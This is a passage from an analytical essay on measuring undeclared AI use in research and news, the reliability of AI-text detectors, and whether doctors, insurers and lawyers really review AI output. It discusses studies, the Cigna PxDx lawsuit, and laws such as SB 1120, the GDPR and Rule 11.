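The method also can't distinguish polishing from drafting. An author who asks AI to smooth her English may end up with many of the same words as one who asks it to write the abstract. Since many publishers exempt help with grammar and style, some of the 39 in every 40 papers that didn't declare AI use broke no rule, and He and Bu acknowledge that they can't say how many. Glynn, a critic whom Bradford interviewed for The Scientist, thinks publishers should stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. Ending the exemption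 would make undeclared use easier to measure, but many careful authors would break the new rule until they learned about it.

### How much a direct question helps

In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose and describe their AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors declared AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, reports that 87% of the declaring authors had used AI to improve their writing. Authors therefore declared this use in about 5% of all submissions, more than ten times the highest rate that He and Bu found in published papers.

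The two studies cover different journals and fields, so the requirement may not explain all of the difference. *JAMA Network Open* allows a closer comparison, because one team counted the declarations its authors made at submission and another counted those in its published articles.

Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals, whose authors had to answer questions about AI. Some use was declared for 2.7% of them, and the rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. The rate at *JAMA Network Open* was 4.1%. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles published in the same journal between January 2022 and March 2025 and found that 15, or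 0.2%, acknowledged help with writing.

Much of this twentyfold gap has other causes. The questions covered data analysis as well as writing. Across the 13 journals, about 58% of the reported reasons for using AI concerned editing or drafting, and counting only those would lower the 4.1% to about 2.4%. The published articles also include 20 months from before September 2023. If all 15 published disclosures came after that, and the journal published at a steady pace, the 0.2% rises to about 0.4%. The remaining gap is nearly sixfold. Some authors presumably reported using AI when asked and then left the statement out of the paper. Editors may also have rejected a larger share of the manuscripts that declared AI.

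So asking authors directly whether they used AI, and counting their answers where they give them, might explain a factor of five or six. Dividing He and Bu's ratio of 40 by that factor would leave about seven uses of AI for each declaration. This rough calculation uses data from one medical journal, but it suggests that much of the apparent concealment comes from counting declarations in the wrong place.

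Much AI use still goes undeclared. AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their 5.7% with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. A researcher who uses AI on one paper in three will still answer yes to a survey. If 60% of researchers did that and the rest never used AI, only 20% of single-author papers would involve it. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Cokyasar cites a Wiley survey from August 2025 in which 84% of researchers used AI tools in their work, and a Springer Nature survey from March 2026 in which nearly half reported frequent use for gathering information and editing. Some of the use that surveys count, such as finding articles, may not require a declaration.

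Large teams could skew the comparison in the opposite direction. The BMJ manuscripts had almost nine authors on average, and any of them might have used AI. The author who filled in the form may not have known whether the others had used it.

Computer scientists declare AI use much more often than medical researchers do. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. *Lexical Diffusion* reports disclosures of AI writing help in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in an ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026. In medical education, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports disclosures in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%).

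Economists have also become more open about using AI, even though their disclosures are largely voluntary. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication. The share disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. Being asked to disclose clearly isn't the only thing that matters, and authors may have less to fear where colleagues accept AI.

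### Running a detector on every text

A detector scores how closely a text resembles AI writing and flags it if the score is high enough. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags, and the detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts it flags. Researchers can test for false positives on writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote themselves. Sensitivity is harder to test on real papers because nobody has a reliable list of the ones written with AI.

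The American Association for Cancer Research screened submissions with an AI-text detector and required authors to disclose AI use. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, analyzed manuscripts and referees' reports submitted to 10 of its journals. The share of abstracts flagged by the detector rose from 0.22% before ChatGPT to 23% in 2024. Over the same period, the share rose from 0.07% to 10% for methods sections and from 0.03% to 4.8% for referees' comments. False positives can explain almost none of that rise.

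Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, according to a Nature report excerpted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). If that means fewer than 25% of the authors whose text Evanko and Di Natale's tool flagged, more than four authors used AI for each one who disclosed it. But the tool couldn't distinguish drafting from editing or translation, and Evanko and Di Natale don't report its sensitivity, so the number of users is uncertain too.

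After the journals banned referees from using AI in late 2023, flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in three months and then began to rise again. The paper's abstract calls this a drop of more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is about 26%.

Wolfrath and colleagues ran a different detector, Originality.ai, on articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 11.3% of the articles from March 2025 and 195 articles over the whole period, of which only 6 (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. However, it also flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before generative AI became popular. If its false positive rate was 1%, about 70 of the 195 were human work, and the disclosure rate among the rest was closer to 5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and also found that Originality.ai tends to classify text as AI-generated.

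The detector also missed many known cases, flagging 6 of the 15 articles whose authors admitted to using AI. Its threshold was 10% AI text, so some of the other nine may have contained too little to be flagged.

### Unlabeled AI text in newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labeled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total. The combined share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

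The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 authors (96.5%) had not disclosed any AI use. But 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI, so most of these authors broke no published rule. Strictly speaking, this isn't undeclared use, even if readers would have liked to know.

The researchers checked 100 AI-generated articles and 100 human-written ones by hand. They found fabricated quotes, wrong statistics or similar errors in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the others, which is some reason to want to know whether an article is AI-generated.

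False positives can explain very little of the 9.1%. Pangram's maker reports a false positive rate of 0.001% on news articles, and Russell and colleagues cite an independent test that found 0.08%. In their own check, Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.10%. Some of these researchers work for Pangram's maker, but outside researchers could repeat that check.

The check also counted "mixed" labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on student essays from before ChatGPT and found a much higher false positive rate when mixed labels counted as AI use. Pangram seems to mislabel newspaper prose less often than student essays. But a mixed label can't show whether a reporter asked AI to write a paragraph or tidy a sentence, and a reporter can also unknowingly quote someone else's AI-generated statement.

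### What detectors miss

Pangram avoids false positives partly by missing a lot of AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language model versions rewrite abstracts that PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%), but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A model's age did not predict how often Pangram missed its rewrites.

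If every author switched from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would detect about 20% of this AI text instead of about 93%, and a journal might mistake the drop for a steep fall in AI use. Counts that rely on Pangram are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. They are also hard to compare from one year to the next, because nobody knows which models the authors used.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and faced the same trade-off. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

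Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but flagged between 38% and 80% of the improved versions, depending on the detector and the years. The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so the edits went slightly beyond the polishing that journals exempt, but they were close enough to it that an author who asked only for polishing might worry about being flagged. When the researchers put AI-written abstracts through a tool designed to evade detectors, fewer than 4% were still flagged.

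Text detectors miss AI work that leaves no trace in the prose. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify mentioned coding, data work or analysis, and his detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven of the disclosing papers. Only about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed AI use, but this is a poor measure of concealment. Fourie treats a flag as a sign that the prose resembles AI writing, not as proof of AI use, and the detector missed most of the papers that disclosed it.

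### What a flag says about one author

Even with a low false positive rate, many of the accused may be innocent if few people used AI. Statisticians call the share of people who used AI the base rate.

Take 10,000 papers and a detector that catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of the papers used AI, the detector flags 1,800 of those 2,000. It also flags 80 of the 8,000 human papers, so 80 of its 1,880 flags are wrong, or about 4%. If only 2% used AI, it has far fewer AI papers to find and slightly more human papers to flag by mistake:

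| | 20% used AI | 2% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2,000 | 200 |
| AI papers flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Human papers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 4% | about 35% |

In general, if *u* is the share of papers that used AI, *t* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *u*) / (*f*(1 − *u*) + *t* × *u*)

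A flag from the same detector is therefore least reliable where the fewest authors use AI. If a journal bans AI and nearly everyone complies, a large share of its flags will fall on people who obeyed. The rate of AI use can also differ between groups at the same journal. Evanko and Di Natale found AI text less than half as often among authors at institutions in English-speaking countries as among other authors, so a flag on a paper from the first group is somewhat weaker evidence of AI use.

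Pangram is a better detector, with a false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured at 0.02%. If it caught 90% of AI use, only about 1% of its flags would be wrong even if just 2% of authors used AI, or 200 in 10,000. If those 200 all used Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 2 human papers, so 5% of its flags would be wrong. But the 0.02% rate is based on one mistake in 5,000, which is too few to measure it precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%, which would make about 21% of the flags wrong in the Muse-Glimmer case.

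An author can also use AI without breaking a rule. In the first case, 1,800 of the 1,880 flags were correct. If half of those 1,800 fell on authors who had used AI only for polishing that the journal exempts, the detector would have flagged 900 permitted users and 80 people who used no AI, so 52% of the flags would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Lowering the false positive rate would not help the 900, because they did use AI.

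Some institutions already act on the results of AI detectors. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened every submission to its 2026 position paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 without review, 18.4% of the total. At the false positive rate they measured, probably no more than one of those papers was written entirely by humans. But they measured that rate on abstracts from a single journal, and other research has found that detectors flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. A rejected author may also have been more candid than one who used Muse-Glimmer or an evasion tool and passed the screening.

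A journal can still use a detector to estimate how common AI use is, because it can correct the total for the detector's errors. In the first case, the detector flags 18.8% of papers. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the 90% detection rate and the false positive rate gives the true share, (18.8 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 20%. This correction doesn't identify the 80 authors who were wrongly flagged, and a journal needs to know who they are before it punishes anyone. The same is true of any other body that polices declarations, including Canada's Federal Court, which requires them for AI-generated content in filings. A flag is a good reason to ask an author for drafts, a version history and an explanation of how they produced the text, but without such evidence it isn't enough to reject a paper or accuse its author of misconduct.

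## Testing whether the reviewer really reviewed

An author's drafts and version history can show how she produced a text, but not whether the person who signed it checked it. To find out, an auditor can measure how long the reviewer spent on each item, how often they sent a draft unchanged or overrode the machine, and how many deliberately planted mistakes they caught. Time and editing logs can make a careless reviewer look diligent or a careful one look idle. Planted mistakes are a better test, but somebody has to design them and keep them from reaching a patient.

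### How long the reviewer took

Messaging software can record when a clinician opens a patient's message and replies to it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* used these times from clinicians who could start from an AI draft or a blank page. The median time between reading a message and acting on it was 53 seconds when they kept at least 10% of a draft and 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. Writing then took less time with a draft (74 seconds compared with 88), so the total time was about the same.

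Clinicians probably spent the extra 19 seconds reading the draft. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read roughly 75 words, or a short reply, but not to also open a vaccination record and check a date. This comparison is rough because clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages.

Reading time was also nearly the same for clinicians who relied on the drafts and those who discarded them. Those who kept at least 10% of the draft took 53 seconds to act, and those who kept less took 54. Individual times are even harder to interpret, because a doctor who saw the patient that morning may need only a few seconds, while another may leave the message open during a phone call. Reading time is most useful for detecting approvals that were too fast for the reviewer to have read the text, such as one second for a one-page letter.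 A reviewer who takes two minutes may still not have read it.

TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that NYU researchers found AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might offset this. In one live trial covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies longer. If reading time later fell, a hospital that bought the software to save time might count this as a success, even if it fell because doctors had stopped checking the drafts.

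### Drafts sent unchanged

A reviewer who changes nothing may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked. Biro and colleagues examined this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies to edit and "send". *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes the four replies that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave information about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

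Twenty doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts containing four errors. Each error got past 13 to 15 of them, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one doctor corrected all four errors and that the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them.

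Many doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. At least 65% of doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft without fixing the error. An auditor who counted edited drafts as reviewed would have given those doctors credit for a review that failed.

Asking the doctors would not have revealed the problem. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although 22% of the drafts they had just handled were faulty. The simulation was small and used fictitious patients. Its results show that review often failed, but not whether AI made the messages worse, because doctors also make mistakes in their own messages and these doctors wrote no replies from scratch for comparison.

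Reviewers can also have a low editing rate when they review thoroughly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI-generated reports on 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They saved no time overall because they still had to verify everything they didn't change. Their editing log would look much like that of a reviewer who made a few minor corrections without checking the rest.

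Reviewers may also make most of their edits for reasons other than correcting errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some by revising AI drafts. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice or patients' expectations. Doctors did less work when they told the AI what to change instead of changing the text themselves, but the AI's revisions introduced errors. A log showing several rounds of such instructions might suggest close attention, but the final version would still need checking.

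### What proper editing costs

A reviewer is more likely to skip a careful edit if it takes longer than writing the message herself. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians would edit drafts, using records from a rural health system connected with Dartmouth College. They trained models on nearly all of the 146,000 patient-clinician conversations they collected and tested the models' drafts on about 700 messages.

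For each test message, a language model compared the AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have had to add to the draft and delete from it. By this measure, the best models saved clinicians 25% to 26% of the editing, while a reply written by a different clinician saved only 24%. Much of the remaining editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than errors by the AI, so an auditor can't assume that a heavily edited draft was a bad one.

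Some of the differences mattered clinically. Without special training or prompting, the smaller models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked the draft only for false statements might have approved it.

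Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says that editing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than starting again. He guesses that drafts help substantially only if doctors have to change less than 30% of them. However, the researchers did not time anyone, and the number of edits is a poor guide to time spent, because a doctor may spend several minutes checking the patient's record before deleting one false sentence.

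A doctor can also avoid checking the AI's draft by discarding it and writing her own reply. An auditor can see when that happens if the hospital keeps both versions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), for example, used Stanford health system records containing the patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply. Comparing the draft with the reply shows what the clinician changed, but not whether she checked what she kept.

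### How often the reviewer overrides the machine

The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Suppose doctors at two clinics each override 20 of 1,000 AI readings of X-rays. At the first clinic, the AI was wrong 20 times and the doctors caught every mistake. At the second, it was wrong 100 times and the doctors caught 20. Both clinics have an override rate of 2%, but the doctors at the second signed 80 wrong readings.

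A high override rate is also inconclusive, because some overrides may replace a correct reading with a wrong one. To interpret the rate, an auditor has to know when the machine was right, which experimenters can ensure by using cases with known answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases with the bare diagnosis, 30% with the reasoning, and 63% to 80% with the ranked list, depending on whether the list's explanations were correct.

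The way the software presents its answer can change how many mistakes get through. If a hospital's radiologists rarely override the software, they may be inattentive, or the software may display a persuasive list. Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistake without the AI, so matching its wrong answer doesn't always mean they failed to review it.

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. This was one of the better results for human review of AI, although some of the gain may have come from the AI itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning made no significant difference in cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format.

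Other experiments have found stronger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

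| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The figures may not apply to real clinics, where the AI may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and may make different kinds of errors.

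Training in the limits of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. All of them could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

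These tests were also short. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research in which people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them answers, and later missed even obvious errors. If that happens in hospitals, a test in the first week after installation will overstate how well reviewers will perform a year later.

### When a doctor with AI does better

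*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assistance reduced serious errors. For each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one general cardiologist made an assessment with AMIE, an experimental system from Google, and another made one without it. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those that had and 24.3% of those that hadn't. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

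The trial shows that cardiologists did better with AMIE than without it, but it doesn't show how much their checking contributed. Measuring that would have required the specialists to also compare the assisted assessments with AMIE's own. The cardiologists caught some mistakes. In one case, AMIE's output included a heart abnormality that appeared nowhere in the imaging reports, and AMIE retracted it when the cardiologist questioned it. The cardiologists reported probable clinically significant fabrications of this kind in 6.5% of cases, which doesn't include any they missed.

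Comparing a draft before and after review shows what the reviewer contributed. In the speech-recognition figures in *For the record*, human checking removed nearly nine-tenths of the clinically significant errors, far more than the third that Biro's doctors corrected. One possible reason is that reviewers expected more errors in the speech-recognition notes, where errors were very common. Most of Biro's drafts were sound, and the researchers, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest this may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, reviewers may become worse at catching errors as AI improves, though patients could still be better off because there would be fewer errors to catch.

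### Planting errors to see who catches them

A seeded error is a known mistake that an auditor places in a reviewer's queue to see whether she catches it. Because the auditor knows where the mistakes are, he can calculate the share she catches, which the other figures can't measure. If an auditor plants 20 errors among a doctor's drafts over several weeks and the doctor catches 6, her catch rate is 30%.

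With so few errors, luck makes a large difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 12% to 54%. A colleague who caught 10 of 20 would have an interval from about 27% to 73%, which overlaps with hers, so this test couldn't show which was the better reviewer.

The catch rate also allows the auditor to estimate how many faulty documents still go out. If *q* is the share of drafts that are faulty and *c* is the catch rate, the share of signed documents that are faulty is

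*q* × (1 − *c*)

If 7% of drafts are faulty and the doctor catches 30% of those, 4.9% of the signed documents are still faulty (7% × 0.7). In every 100 documents, she corrects about 2 faulty ones and signs about 5 that are still faulty. This assumes that she fixes and then signs every faulty draft she catches, and adds no new errors.

| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Signed documents still faulty |
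|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% | 3.2% to 6.2% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% | 4.4% to 5.3% |

The range in the last column allows for chance in the seeded test, but it is calculated as if the 7% were known exactly. In practice, the auditor would have to estimate that figure too, by giving an expert plenty of time to examine a random sample of drafts.

A larger test is more precise but takes longer. If one draft in 50 contains a seeded error, a doctor who handles 40 drafts a day will see 20 seeded errors in 25 working days and 200 in about a year. A clinic can reach 200 in five weeks by pooling the results of ten doctors, but the pooled results would show whether its review process works, not which doctors are careless.

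Planting more errors would speed up the test, but it might also put the doctors on alert and raise their catch rate above its usual level. The choice of errors also matters. A misspelled drug name tests whether the doctor reads the draft, a wrong vaccination date tests whether she opens the record, and a missing warning tests whether she thinks about the patient. An auditor who plants only spelling mistakes could report an excellent catch rate for a doctor who never opens a record. If the doctor approves a planted error, the software must intercept it before it reaches the patient.

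An auditor can have a second expert re-examine a sample of signed documents instead of planting errors. This finds errors the AI really makes, but it requires many documents when errors are rare. At a rate of 4.9%, a sample of 100 would contain only about five errors on average, and the second expert might also miss some of them.

### Cigna's batch denials

Health insurers use doctors' signatures to refuse payment as well as to approve treatment. In March 2023, the investigative news organization ProPublica described a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. A computer flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

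Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled.

One denial concerned a \$350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

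Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

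That list does not mention the patient's medical record, so the two sides disagree about what a review has to include as well as how long it took. Comparing two codes with a policy might take only a few seconds, and a doctor could consider the policy once and apply it to fifty identical mismatches in a batch. But this would resemble what Philip Jackson did when he approved a form letter and let his signature go out on a million copies. The doctor would be judging a rule, while the letter to van Terheyden presented a judgment about his test.

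Cigna has one reasonable point about review time, which is that reading each patient's file won't change the answer if the policy excludes a test for everyone with a certain diagnosis. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. The override rate, meaning how often a doctor looked at a flagged claim and decided to pay it, would help test that. ProPublica could not establish how many claims Cigna approved among those that went through the system.

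Appeals provide another check, but a weak one. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse 4% of PxDx denials, and the other 96% would stand mostly because nobody had challenged them. The 80% figure is the approximate share of appealed denials overturned in a different part of the business, Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, according to a later ProPublica report. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorize treatment. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so unappealed denials may have been sounder.

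### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed on March 31, 2025. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because its doctors used it. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case, so he assumed their allegations were true.

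Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and had violated California's unfair business practices law. Three of the six named patients had to leave the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. A denial letter with a doctor's name on it gives the patient little evidence of whether an algorithm was used. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have also denied using an algorithm on plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult.

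Another patient dropped out in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. The schedule both sides proposed in 2025 set May 1, 2026, as the end of the exchange of evidence and late August to late December for written arguments over whether the case could become a class action. It set no trial date. Drozd's ruling establishes that pressing a button may not satisfy a promise of medical judgment, but how Cigna's doctors worked remains in dispute.

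### What the law asks of a reviewer

California already allowed only licensed doctors or other qualified professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, added rules for insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in these decisions. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make the decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

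Under this wording, an insurer would gain nothing by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm, because a list of codes in a computer is still a software tool. Comparing a procedure code with a diagnosis code would probably also fall short, since the reviewer has to consider the individual patient. SB 1120 is therefore much easier to audit than AB 3030, which lets a provider's reading of a patient message replace the AI notice without specifying what the provider must look at. An auditor can check whether the reviewer opened the records, but opening them doesn't prove that she considered them, and SB 1120 sets no minimum review time or catch rate. It also generally doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, because federal law overrides state insurance rules for those plans.

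Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can take a decision outside this rule by involving a person, so regulators had to define how much involvement counts. Their guidelines, adopted in 2018, require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's result without any real influence on it doesn't count.

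Courts have also examined whether the formal decision-maker really made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had little more than symbolic involvement when Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts. If reviewers never overrode a system in thousands of cases, that would be good evidence of symbolic review, but a very accurate system could also have no overrides. An employer with such a system would need to show that its reviewers could recognize a bad recommendation, which a seeded test measures.

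Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many AI medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

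A system like PxDx might fall outside Article 14, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such limit. Article 14 also concerns what reviewers are able to do rather than whether they do it, so a hospital could have software with a good override button that nobody uses. The article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question its output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

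## Holding lawyers to what they sign

When lawyers draft with AI, the language model sometimes invents court decisions, complete with party names and page numbers. These work something like the planted mistakes in a seeded-error test, although nobody planted them. Anyone with a legal database can find out within a minute that such a decision doesn't exist, and a lawyer who had looked for it would have taken it out. An invented decision that reaches a judge is therefore good evidence that nobody checked the filing, and the judge can see from the signature whom to ask about it.

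### What the signature certifies

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every written filing in a civil case. Whoever files certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, that the factual claims have evidence or probably will, and that the filing has no improper purpose such as delay. Honestly believing the citations are right doesn't satisfy the rule if the signer made no reasonable effort to check them.

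Rule 11 requires the signer of a filing to have checked it, whoever wrote it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer cannot leave this duty to a partner or a trusted junior. Since 1993, the signer's firm has shared responsibility for a violation unless the circumstances are exceptional.

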